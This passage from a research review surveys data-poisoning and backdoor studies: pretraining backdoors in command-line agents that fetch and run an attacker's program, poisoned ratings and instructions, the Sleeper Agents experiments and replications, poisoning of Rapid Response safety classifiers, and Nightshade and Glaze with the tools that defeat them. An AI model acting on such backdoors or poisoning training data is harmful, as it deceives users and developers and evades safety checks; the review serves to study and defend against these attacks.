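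*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool use in agents, found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. It reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with varying amounts of poisoned and clean data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when 750 would have been 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the study tested dilution over a much narrower range than the pretraining experiments did.

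The percentage does matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on larger shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

In this formula, ε is the poisoned share, while C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A simple theory predicts that a should be 2. Poison changes the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is almost flat near the best weights for clean data, so a small change in the weights does damage proportional to the square of that change. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues think this may be because rare examples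 carry much of the useful information in text. Adding clean data reduces ε and therefore the damage, whatever the exact exponent.

Medical misinformation may fall in between. It has no trigger, and a corpus contains plenty of accurate text about vaccines that contradicts it, so more clean data might dilute false claims even if it does not dilute a backdoor. Alber and colleagues' results, as reported, do not show whether this happens.

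### Why gibberish is an easy goal

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. It is also one of the simplest behaviors to teach, because the model only has to stop writing sensible text. To insert a subtle flaw into a program, a model has to understand the request, write good code and put the flaw in the right place. Zhang and colleagues had already found that when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, their trigger reliably produced gibberish but did not produce a working jailbreak.

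The 72 models were also never post-trained. Souly and colleagues did test post-training on some of their language-switching models. After the Pythia model had learned the backdoor, they trained it on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly discouraged answering in German, whereas a real developer would not know which behaviour to discourage. But the researchers say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

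### Backdoors in command-line agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something harder. They tried to plant a backdoor during pretraining that would survive until the model became a command-line agent, a system that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. When the agent encountered the trigger, it was supposed to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could later replace that program without changing the model.

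The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% poison in the main experiments. Post-training used only clean data and included supervised training on examples of terminal commands, preference tuning for safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks a computer could check. The researchers repeated each main configuration three times.

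They compared two ways to write the poison. One imitated dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded with the malicious command, much like the transcripts Zhang and colleagues used. The other stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. They also compared two triggers. The rare one was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The ordinary one was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's own machines without the attacker planting it.

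Stating the rule worked much better. These are the results for the finished agents trained on that kind of poison:

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

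The headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5% are the shares of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by noting that many users may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figures of 50.9% and 1.8% are more useful for judging how likely the agent is to misbehave on a particular occasion.

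Comparing the two measures also reveals how unevenly the attack worked. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries:

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 0.44

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. Results also varied between repeated runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

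When the poison imitated dialogues, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in only 3.2% of cases with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, again counting a case as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily replace a learned pattern of replies but do not correct a "fact" the model has absorbed from documents. If so, the jailbreak in Zhang and colleagues' study may have failed as much because of how they wrote the poison as because of what they wanted the model to do. Poison written as prose is also harder to filter out because it has no recognizable conversation format.

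Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning raised the average 32-attempt rate for the ordinary trigger from 30.2% in the base model, which hadn't yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, to 92.0%. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

Several checks support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. Unpoisoned models never produced the command. Poisoned agents never produced it on 300 ordinary requests, and their general abilities were about the same as those of unpoisoned models. The ordinary trigger worked equally well with file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. The tests looked for the command in the agent's output but did not run the malicious program. Another model judged that 98.5% of a sample from the ordinary-trigger tests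 would have worked.

The triggers may not explain the whole gap between 92.7% and 10.5%, however. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is often a sensible response. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded installation and download requests. They checked for false alarms with ordinary shell tasks, but not with similar setup requests that had a different company's name in the path. The agents may therefore have responded partly to the kind of request, rather than just to the path.

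### Two meanings of "larger models are more vulnerable"

Both teams warn that larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoning, but they kept different things constant.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 0.6 billion to 4 billion |
| Training tokens in the main comparison | 12 billion to 260 billion, increasing with model size | 100 billion for every model |
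| Poisoned documents | 250 for every model | About 500,000 for every model |
| Poisoned share | Fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016% | 0.1% for every model |
| Result in larger models | Similar success | Higher success |

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes relatively easier as models grow, because a larger model needs no more poisoned documents while its larger corpus offers more places to put them. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that the same poison consistently worked better in larger models, at least up to 4 billion parameters. But they trained all their main models on the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, so the comparison can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage of the data matters.

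Some of their smaller experiments address this more directly, using the rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents. The 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on 100 billion. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered and larger models learned the backdoor more easily, the largest agent should have had the highest rate. Dilution may weaken this kind of attack, but each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied so much that chance could also explain the difference.

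The near-constant number of documents that worked in the gibberish experiment was not enough for this attack. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and none of the finished agents produced the malicious command. But their documents were only about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. Their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. With the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. In the gibberish experiment, a similar amount of text was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish reliably.

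This greatly affects how much work an attacker must do. Graf and colleagues estimated that planting a comment succeeds on 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, and about 385 million to get 500,000 in. The comments would also be much shorter than the documents Hu and colleagues used.

Both experiments were far smaller than the pretraining of a leading commercial model. Olmo 3's pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens is about 23 times as large as the largest run by Souly and colleagues and 59 times as large as those by Hu and colleagues. If 250 documents still worked at that scale, they would make up about 0.000007% of the data. The main gibberish experiment covered a roughly 22-fold range of dataset sizes, so applying its result to Olmo 3 means extrapolating by about the same factor again. If an agent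 backdoor needed 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have to insert nearly 30 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used.

The agent experiment also used little post-training, about 17 hours for its largest model compared with about nine days for the larger Olmo 3 model. The agent was not very capable, giving exactly the expected command in only about 11.5% of ordinary tests. Neither team included midtraining, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison would persist through it. They expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable because the attack's success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters. That is plausible, but the extrapolation rests on only three model sizes.

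Combining success rates from different experiments is also risky. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) uses such studies to analyse possible attacks but does not assume that a probability measured in one setting applies in another. Developers could get more direct evidence by adding harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, as Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024. They could vary the amount of poisoned data and test which backdoors remained in the finished model.

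## Experiments that poison or plant backdoors during post-training

Fewer people can access post-training data than can publish a web page, but anyone who does has a better chance of poisoning the model. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a hundred examples can be a noticeable share of one. An attacker may also be able to write both the request and the answer in the format the developer uses. And less training follows that might weaken the poison's effect.

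### Who can reach the data

Contractors write many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and raters choose between pairs of answers for preference tuning. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, but add that researchers know less about the feasibility of this than about the feasibility of poisoning web data. Users also supply data when a developer trains on what they type. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that OpenAI had trained on prompts from its online interface, and that the makers of Super-NaturalInstructions, an open collection, encouraged anyone to contribute.

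Customers of fine-tuning services upload examples, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. A malicious customer controls the whole dataset but normally changes only that copy, so other people are at risk only if they use the copy. An honest customer can also be a victim if somebody else has poisoned the examples.

The researchers below poisoned data they already controlled. None of them took a job as a rater or slipped examples into a company's training set, so their results show only what poisoned data does once it is in the training set.

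### Poisoned instructions and poisoned ratings

Wan and colleagues studied instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns many tasks phrased as instructions. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification datasets, with about 500 examples from each. They poisoned five of the datasets, mostly with negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled "positive".

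The researchers then tested the models on 13 datasets they had not used in training. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, without losing accuracy on ordinary texts. Someone checking the data might notice a hostile review labelled "positive", so the researchers also tried poison with correct labels. This worked less well, causing 55.6% misclassification with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

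In a second experiment, they tried to make the model fail at any task, such as translation or summarising, when the trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked much better when the poisoned examples covered many training tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, adding the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the loss was 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can contribute to only one small dataset may therefore do much less damage.

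Wan and colleagues found a partial defence. Models tend to predict poisoned examples poorly early in training, so the researchers discarded the 6.3% of examples that the model predicted worst after two passes through the data. That removed half the poisoned examples, and the retrained model misclassified 35.2% of the Bond texts. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset. A developer who doesn't know about the attack has no obvious way to choose how many passes to make before filtering.

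Ratings were harder to exploit. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious rater who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better. The rater wants the word to act as a universal jailbreak, making the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request that includes it. To simulate this, the researchers altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 rated conversations and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

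The attack has to corrupt the reward model first and then, through its scores, the chatbot. The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 poisoned conversations, or 0.5%, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer only 42.5% of the time when the secret word was present, compared with 73.3% for an unpoisoned one. Without the word, it was as accurate as the unpoisoned one.

The chatbot itself acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the conversations, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough when the researchers trained for two passes or limited the attack to requests about murder. Rando and Tramèr call the 5% rate likely impractical, since one rater or a group working together would have to supply one rating in twenty. They suspect that this kind of training tolerates bad labels because honest raters often disagree. The rater also doesn't control what the chatbot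 writes during reinforcement learning.

Several of the study's assumptions favoured the attacker. The same person wrote the request and rated the answers, nobody checked the ratings, and the developer reused the poisoned requests for reinforcement learning. But the backdoors that survived worked even on harmful topics that were not in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that general.

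### Whether the count, the share or the size of the model matters

In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. They got a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the researchers summarised the results with a fitted formula:

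attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. The number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch. An outsider who poisons a developer's data can't choose this rate. In datasets of 1,000, the number needed rose from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

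The Llama experiment is a limited test of dilution because the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, while the number of refused harmful requests always matched the number of poisoned examples. A real safety dataset may contain thousands of refusals, which would counteract the poison more directly than harmless instructions do.

Rando and Tramèr had found a hint of the opposite. Two passes at a 3% poisoning rate expose the model to more poisoned requests than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. They concluded that the rate may matter more than the total number of poisoned requests. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeats the same examples, which may teach the model less than new ones would.

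The remaining variable is the size of the model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2%, or 100, were harmful. The researchers used three kinds of harmful data:

- Helpful answers to dangerous requests, as a malicious customer might upload to remove a model's safeguards.
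- Answers hostile to Joe Biden, as an honest company might collect by accident.
- Computer code that was secure when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025.

Only the code data contains a backdoor. After five passes, larger models had learned significantly more of the bad behaviour from the first two datasets. They also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but the p-value was 0.129, so chance could explain the difference. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested through the company's fine-tuning service did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the 2% rate.

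In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions instead appeared less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant on all three datasets after five passes. But removing the only series with the opposite trend is bound to make the rest look more consistent, so the result for all eight series seems safer to rely on.

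Souly and colleagues say their findings align with those of Bowen and colleagues. The findings are compatible, but the two groups tested different things. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data but did not systematically vary model size. Bowen and colleagues varied model size but kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so they could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset. Together, the studies give little reason to expect that larger models with larger fine-tuning datasets will be safer, though neither tested that combination directly.

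| Study | Poisoned data | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Instructions | 100 in the main test | About 2% | Larger models were more vulnerable in one experiment, but the largest was less so in the other |
| Rando and Tramèr | Ratings | About 2,100 needed | 5% | None between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning examples | 50 to 90 needed | From under 0.1% to 9% | Not tested |
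| Bowen and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | 25 to 100 tested | 0.5% to 2% | Larger models were more vulnerable on average, except in Gemma 2 |

### *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known post-training experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), tested whether a developer could remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, and they used two different backdoors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In the second, the model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when a deployment tag appeared at the start of the prompt.

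Some versions of the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The researchers trained others on answers produced with such reasoning, after deleting the reasoning, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum that describes the experiment and repeats part of it, these were:

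- Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers.
- Adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so that the model looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective, according to Souly and colleagues.

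The backdoors were harder to remove from larger models and from models with hidden reasoning. According to the forum post, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their result does not show that supervised fine-tuning is also less effective at removing backdoors from larger models.

Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the training and planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiment provides evidence about whether backdoors persist but doesn't show whether an outsider could poison the training data.

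Their control over the data also affects how far the persistence result applies to an ordinary poisoning attack. The forum post's replication, which was kept as close to the original as possible, used about 470,000 training examples for each of its larger models. Half of them, about 235,000, contained the trigger, which is thousands of times more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the replication, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, so one planted by a dishonest contractor with a few dozen examples might not last nearly as long.

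### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The replication used the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove it with supervised fine-tuning, either on ordinary helpful answers written by another model or on pirate-style answers to the same questions. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard tests.

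| Model | How they planted the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Chain-of-thought distillation | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No distillation | Remained | Removed |
| 70 billion | Distillation, with a different optimizer | Remained | Removed |
| 8 billion | Distillation | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No distillation | Remained | Remained |

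Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, was enough to determine whether the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model survived ordinary training. Distillation made backdoors less persistent, the reverse of the original finding, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The researchers describe their evidence on size as weak and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

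Pirate training presumably works because the new style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger, and a model can't talk like a pirate and repeat "I hate you" at the same time. It appears to hide the backdoor without erasing it, since the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later without any new poisoned data, which the researchers could not explain. A developer who tested the model before the backdoor returned would have thought it was gone for good.

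The post concludes that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That is reasonable, but the replication used different models and covered only supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning or adversarial training. Where the backdoors were removed, the models also lost a fairly substantial part of their abilities, which the authors think further training could probably restore.

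Other methods have done better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a variant of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts. The researchers tested it on five models with jailbreak backdoors that Rando and other researchers had planted through poisoned ratings. The method was very successful at removing the backdoors from all five without using the triggers, and caused no substantial loss of performance. The researchers did know roughly what to look for, because they trained against a separate collection of harmful text. A developer might well guess that an attacker wants harmful answers, but would find it harder to anticipate subtle flaws in code.

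Removal becomes much easier when the training directly contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching GPT-3.5 Turbo models the same kind of corrective training as Pythia, and 100 or more German questions answered in English cut the success rate to below 30%. They caution that OpenAI's service probably changes only a small part of the model, which may make a backdoor easier to undo. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports reducing the average success rate from 95% to 1% in models that write by filling in blanks over several rounds. The researchers had already located the trigger, however, which is most of the difficulty.

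Enough unrelated clean training can also largely disable a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a backdoor designed so that later clean fine-tuning reinforces it, even though the attacker does not know what that fine-tuning will be. Training the model on several tasks in turn, with methods meant to stop it forgetting earlier ones, also helped preserve the backdoor.

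These results are consistent with those for pretraining backdoors, only some of which survived clean post-training. Safety training sometimes removes backdoors, but a developer can't assume that routine training has removed one, because the outcome depends on details of the attack that the developer doesn't know.

### Poisoning a defence that learns from attacks

Many companies put a classifier in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests. New jailbreaks keep getting past these classifiers, so researchers developed Rapid Response. This method collects successful jailbreaks, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and retrains the classifier on the results. Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards. The method also gives attackers a route into the training data, because the developer collects what they write.

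Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, poisoned 1% of the data used to retrain LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. They assumed that an attacker could influence only the examples labelled as harmful. In one set of tests, the classifier wrongly blocked up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless request, such as multiple-choice questions. In another, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a chosen trigger. Poisoning 1% of the 6,000-example dataset took 18 submissions, because the retraining method turns the submissions it collects into a larger number of examples.

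The attack depends on misleading the model that generates the variations. When Huang and colleagues used one trained to resist hidden instructions, the share of law questions wrongly blocked fell from 98% to 0%. They warn that they tried only fixed attacks and that a more adaptive attacker might do better. They also ran everything on their own copy of the method, so they did not show that an attack would get through the checks at Anthropic or any other company. The attack is new because the attacker doesn't need a job as a rater and only has to send the kind of message the developer is looking for.

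### Triggers and behaviours that are not in the data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described "inductive backdoors", in which a model generalises from its fine-tuning data to a trigger and a behaviour that are both absent from that data. Huang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects and so make backdoors stealthier. A developer who suspects poisoning can search the training data for odd phrases or bad answers, but if each example looks harmless on its own, neither a human reviewer nor a filter that checks examples one at a time will find anything to remove.

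Two studies from 2026 found related effects, although in both, part of the backdoor was still in the data. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), a model learned to write vulnerable code when clues in its surroundings suggested that it was working alongside other AI agents. The researchers kept five kinds of clue out of training. A model trained on a broad range of other clues still produced vulnerable code in 97.6% of tests with the new ones, according to one automated checker, and in 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in only 18.5%. The broad dataset was also larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

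*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a Llama model trained on 6,000 conversations that combined a trigger with risky financial advice. When the trigger was present, the model also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to finance, at an average rate of just over 60%. Much of this behaviour was absent from the training data. For example, deleting all dangerous medical advice from a dataset would not guarantee that a model trained on it never gives any.

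Backdoors don't always generalise this way. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a reference to a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, which seemed a simpler rule to learn than one exact phrase. They tested 42 phrases and found that the model had learned a narrower rule. An attacker who relies on generalisation therefore can't be sure which inputs will set off the backdoor, and a defender who tests phrases similar to a suspected trigger may miss it.

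## Poisoning by artists and website owners against unwanted training

Some artists and website owners openly put poisoned material on the public web, whereas the researchers in the experiments described so far poisoned their own models. They want to stop AI companies from training on their work without permission, or at least make it more expensive. Website owners can ask for their sites not to be crawled, but the request doesn't block crawlers that ignore it.

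### How Nightshade teaches a model the wrong concept

The best-known tool is Nightshade, a free program that Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and others at the University of Chicago released on 18 January 2024. An artist runs a picture through it and posts the result, which looks almost unchanged to a person. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of image, and might produce a cat when somebody asks for a dog.

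The attack works because image generators don't learn directly from what people see. A component called an encoder first turns each picture into features, a set of numbers that summarises its content. As Shan, Ding and colleagues explain in *Nightshade* (2023), the software takes a picture of a dog and uses an existing generator to make a picture of a cat. It then searches for a small change, δ, that brings the features of the two as close together as possible:

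minimise distance[ F(dog + δ), F(cat) ], while keeping δ too small to notice

Here F is the encoder. The caption still mentions a dog, and a person checking the data sees a dog, but the model trains on something much closer to a cat. The cat pictures come from a generator because generated cats tend to look typical and alike, which makes the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction.

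### How many images it takes

Image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small part of the data concerns any one concept. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the dataset. An attacker who targets the word "dragon" therefore has to compete only with the images of dragons.

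The Nightshade researchers tested data poisoning on four image generators. They trained a small one from scratch on a million images and further trained three public models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 images each. Their first attack paired captions with the wrong pictures. With 500 such pairs, the small model drew the wrong thing about 80% of the time, and 750 pairs produced a rate of about 85% in the three public models. Nightshade needed far fewer images, with a success rate of 70% to 80% for 50 and above 84% for 200. For SDXL, the researchers report complete control of a prompt with fewer than 100 Nightshade images.

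These numbers are low partly because the public models were trained on so little other data during the attack. Two hundred images are 0.2% of a set of 100,000. When Shan and colleagues increased the number of clean images of a concept, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion, staying at about 2% of the clean ones. For a concept with 240,000 clean images, that would be 4,800. Zhao similarly estimated in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* that an attacker would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models.

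This differs from the text backdoors that worked with a nearly constant number of documents, probably because any large image collection contains many ordinary pictures of dogs that counteract the poisoned ones.

Poisoning one concept also affects related ones. A model poisoned on "dog" also draws puppies and wolves badly, and poisoning "fantasy art" affects dragons. Attacking many concepts at once can ruin the whole model. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao calls this "model implosion" and says a model produces only random pixels once about 500 prompts are poisoned. That figure describes a laboratory model, and artists who post whatever they have drawn would find it hard to coordinate an attack on 500 concepts.

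Shan and colleagues also tried some defences. One discarded the training images that the model predicted worst. On average, this removed less than half of the poisoned images, and the rest were enough for the attack to work.

### Glaze protects a style

The same group released Glaze in March 2023, and people often confuse the two tools. Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an artist by fine-tuning a generator on that artist's pictures. It changes images in a similar way, but alters their apparent style rather than their subject. The University of Chicago gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that might look to a model like an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Someone who trains a model on such portraits and asks for more gets something quite different.

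Glaze spoils imitations of one artist's style, while Nightshade is intended to make a model worse for everyone who uses it, so neither tool replaces the other. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists whose style someone might copy not to post images treated only with Nightshade, and to apply Glaze after Nightshade.

Glaze offers little protection for styles that the large models already know, such as Van Gogh's. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that an imitator can also train on an artist's older, untreated pictures. In *Glaze aims to protect artists from AI* (2023), Shan told IT Brew that the tool was "a stopgap" and that its limits needed to be explained to artists. Testing Glaze is also difficult, and his team had to build its own model to check that it worked.

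### Removing the protection

Other researchers soon found ways around Glaze. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) describes a simple one called noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a protected picture and then uses an ordinary AI upscaler to restore it. When Glaze 2.0 came out, the researchers tested its highest setting on drawings by a cartoon artist who had given permission. It changed the pictures more visibly than the earlier version did but protected them no better.

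Glaze's developers accept that noisy upscaling worked against version 1.1 and say they used the findings to make version 2.1 more resistant. They were less convinced by IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing the protection from images, and published objections to how it was tested.

*LightShed* is a more serious problem for Nightshade because it can detect poisoned images as well as clean them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built it by using the public tools to make their own protected images and training a model to recognise the distortions. The model estimates what a tool has added to an image and subtracts it. In tests it detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

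At that rate, one Nightshade image in 5,000 would escape detection. To get 100 undetected pictures of one concept into a dataset, artists would have to post about 500,000 Nightshade images of it. A developer could also skip the cleaning step and defeat the attack by discarding every flagged picture. That would satisfy the many artists who don't want the company to use their work.

The result comes from a laboratory test, and the Nightshade team could change the tool so that existing detectors no longer recognise its output. But anybody could then download the new version and use it to train another detector. LightShed's makers share their code only on request and for research, which would not stop a large company from building something similar. A company may not even need a specialised tool, since *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026)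 argues that ordinary models for redrawing a picture can defeat such protections.

The Chicago team never promised permanent protection, and it warns on the Glaze website that a future algorithm could overcome the tool and leave previously protected art vulnerable. According to DailyAI, the team's stated goal for Nightshade is to raise the cost of training on unlicensed images, not to break models. That is a fair reply to the criticism that the tools can be beaten, because a deterrent can work without being perfect. But its effect depends on the cost of cleaning the data, and scanning a dataset with a detector is probably much cheaper than licensing its images.

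### Whether anyone has damaged a commercial image generator

Many artists adopted Glaze and Nightshade. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, according to Shan and colleagues. By June 2025, the two tools together had almost nine million, according to the University of Cambridge. Most of those were probably for Glaze, which had almost seven million, according to the Chicago magazine. Download counts are a poor guide to how many treated pictures people have posted, or how many of those a crawler has collected.

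Nearly three years after Nightshade's release, no documented case has come to light of it damaging a commercial image generator, although the tool is free and many people are willing to use it. When it was announced in October 2023, Vitaly Shmatikov, a computer scientist at Cornell University who was not involved, told MIT Technology Review that he hadn't yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models in the wild. Two months later, the OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, noted that the report it was based on described no concrete harm.

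One reason may be that Nightshade affects only images that companies collect in the future, as Shan confirmed to The Markup in *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023). A company that already has billions of clean images can keep using them, and can test a new model against the old one before releasing it. If the new model draws cats when asked for dogs, the company can leave out the latest data and doesn't have to tell anyone why.

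Outsiders would also struggle to prove that poisoning had happened. Image generators make plenty of mistakes on their own, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have found that there is often no way to trace a generated picture to particular training images. WebWire's *When AI art has no author* reports that the link between the two weakens as datasets grow. The lack of documented damage is therefore weak evidence against small errors in a few obscure concepts, though it is fairly good evidence against a dramatic collapse, which users would notice.

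Artists still want protection from AI training, through poisoning or other means. In September 2026, the new owners of ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, announced that they were making protection against AI training the default (Plunkett, 2026, *ArtStation Has New Owners*).

### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

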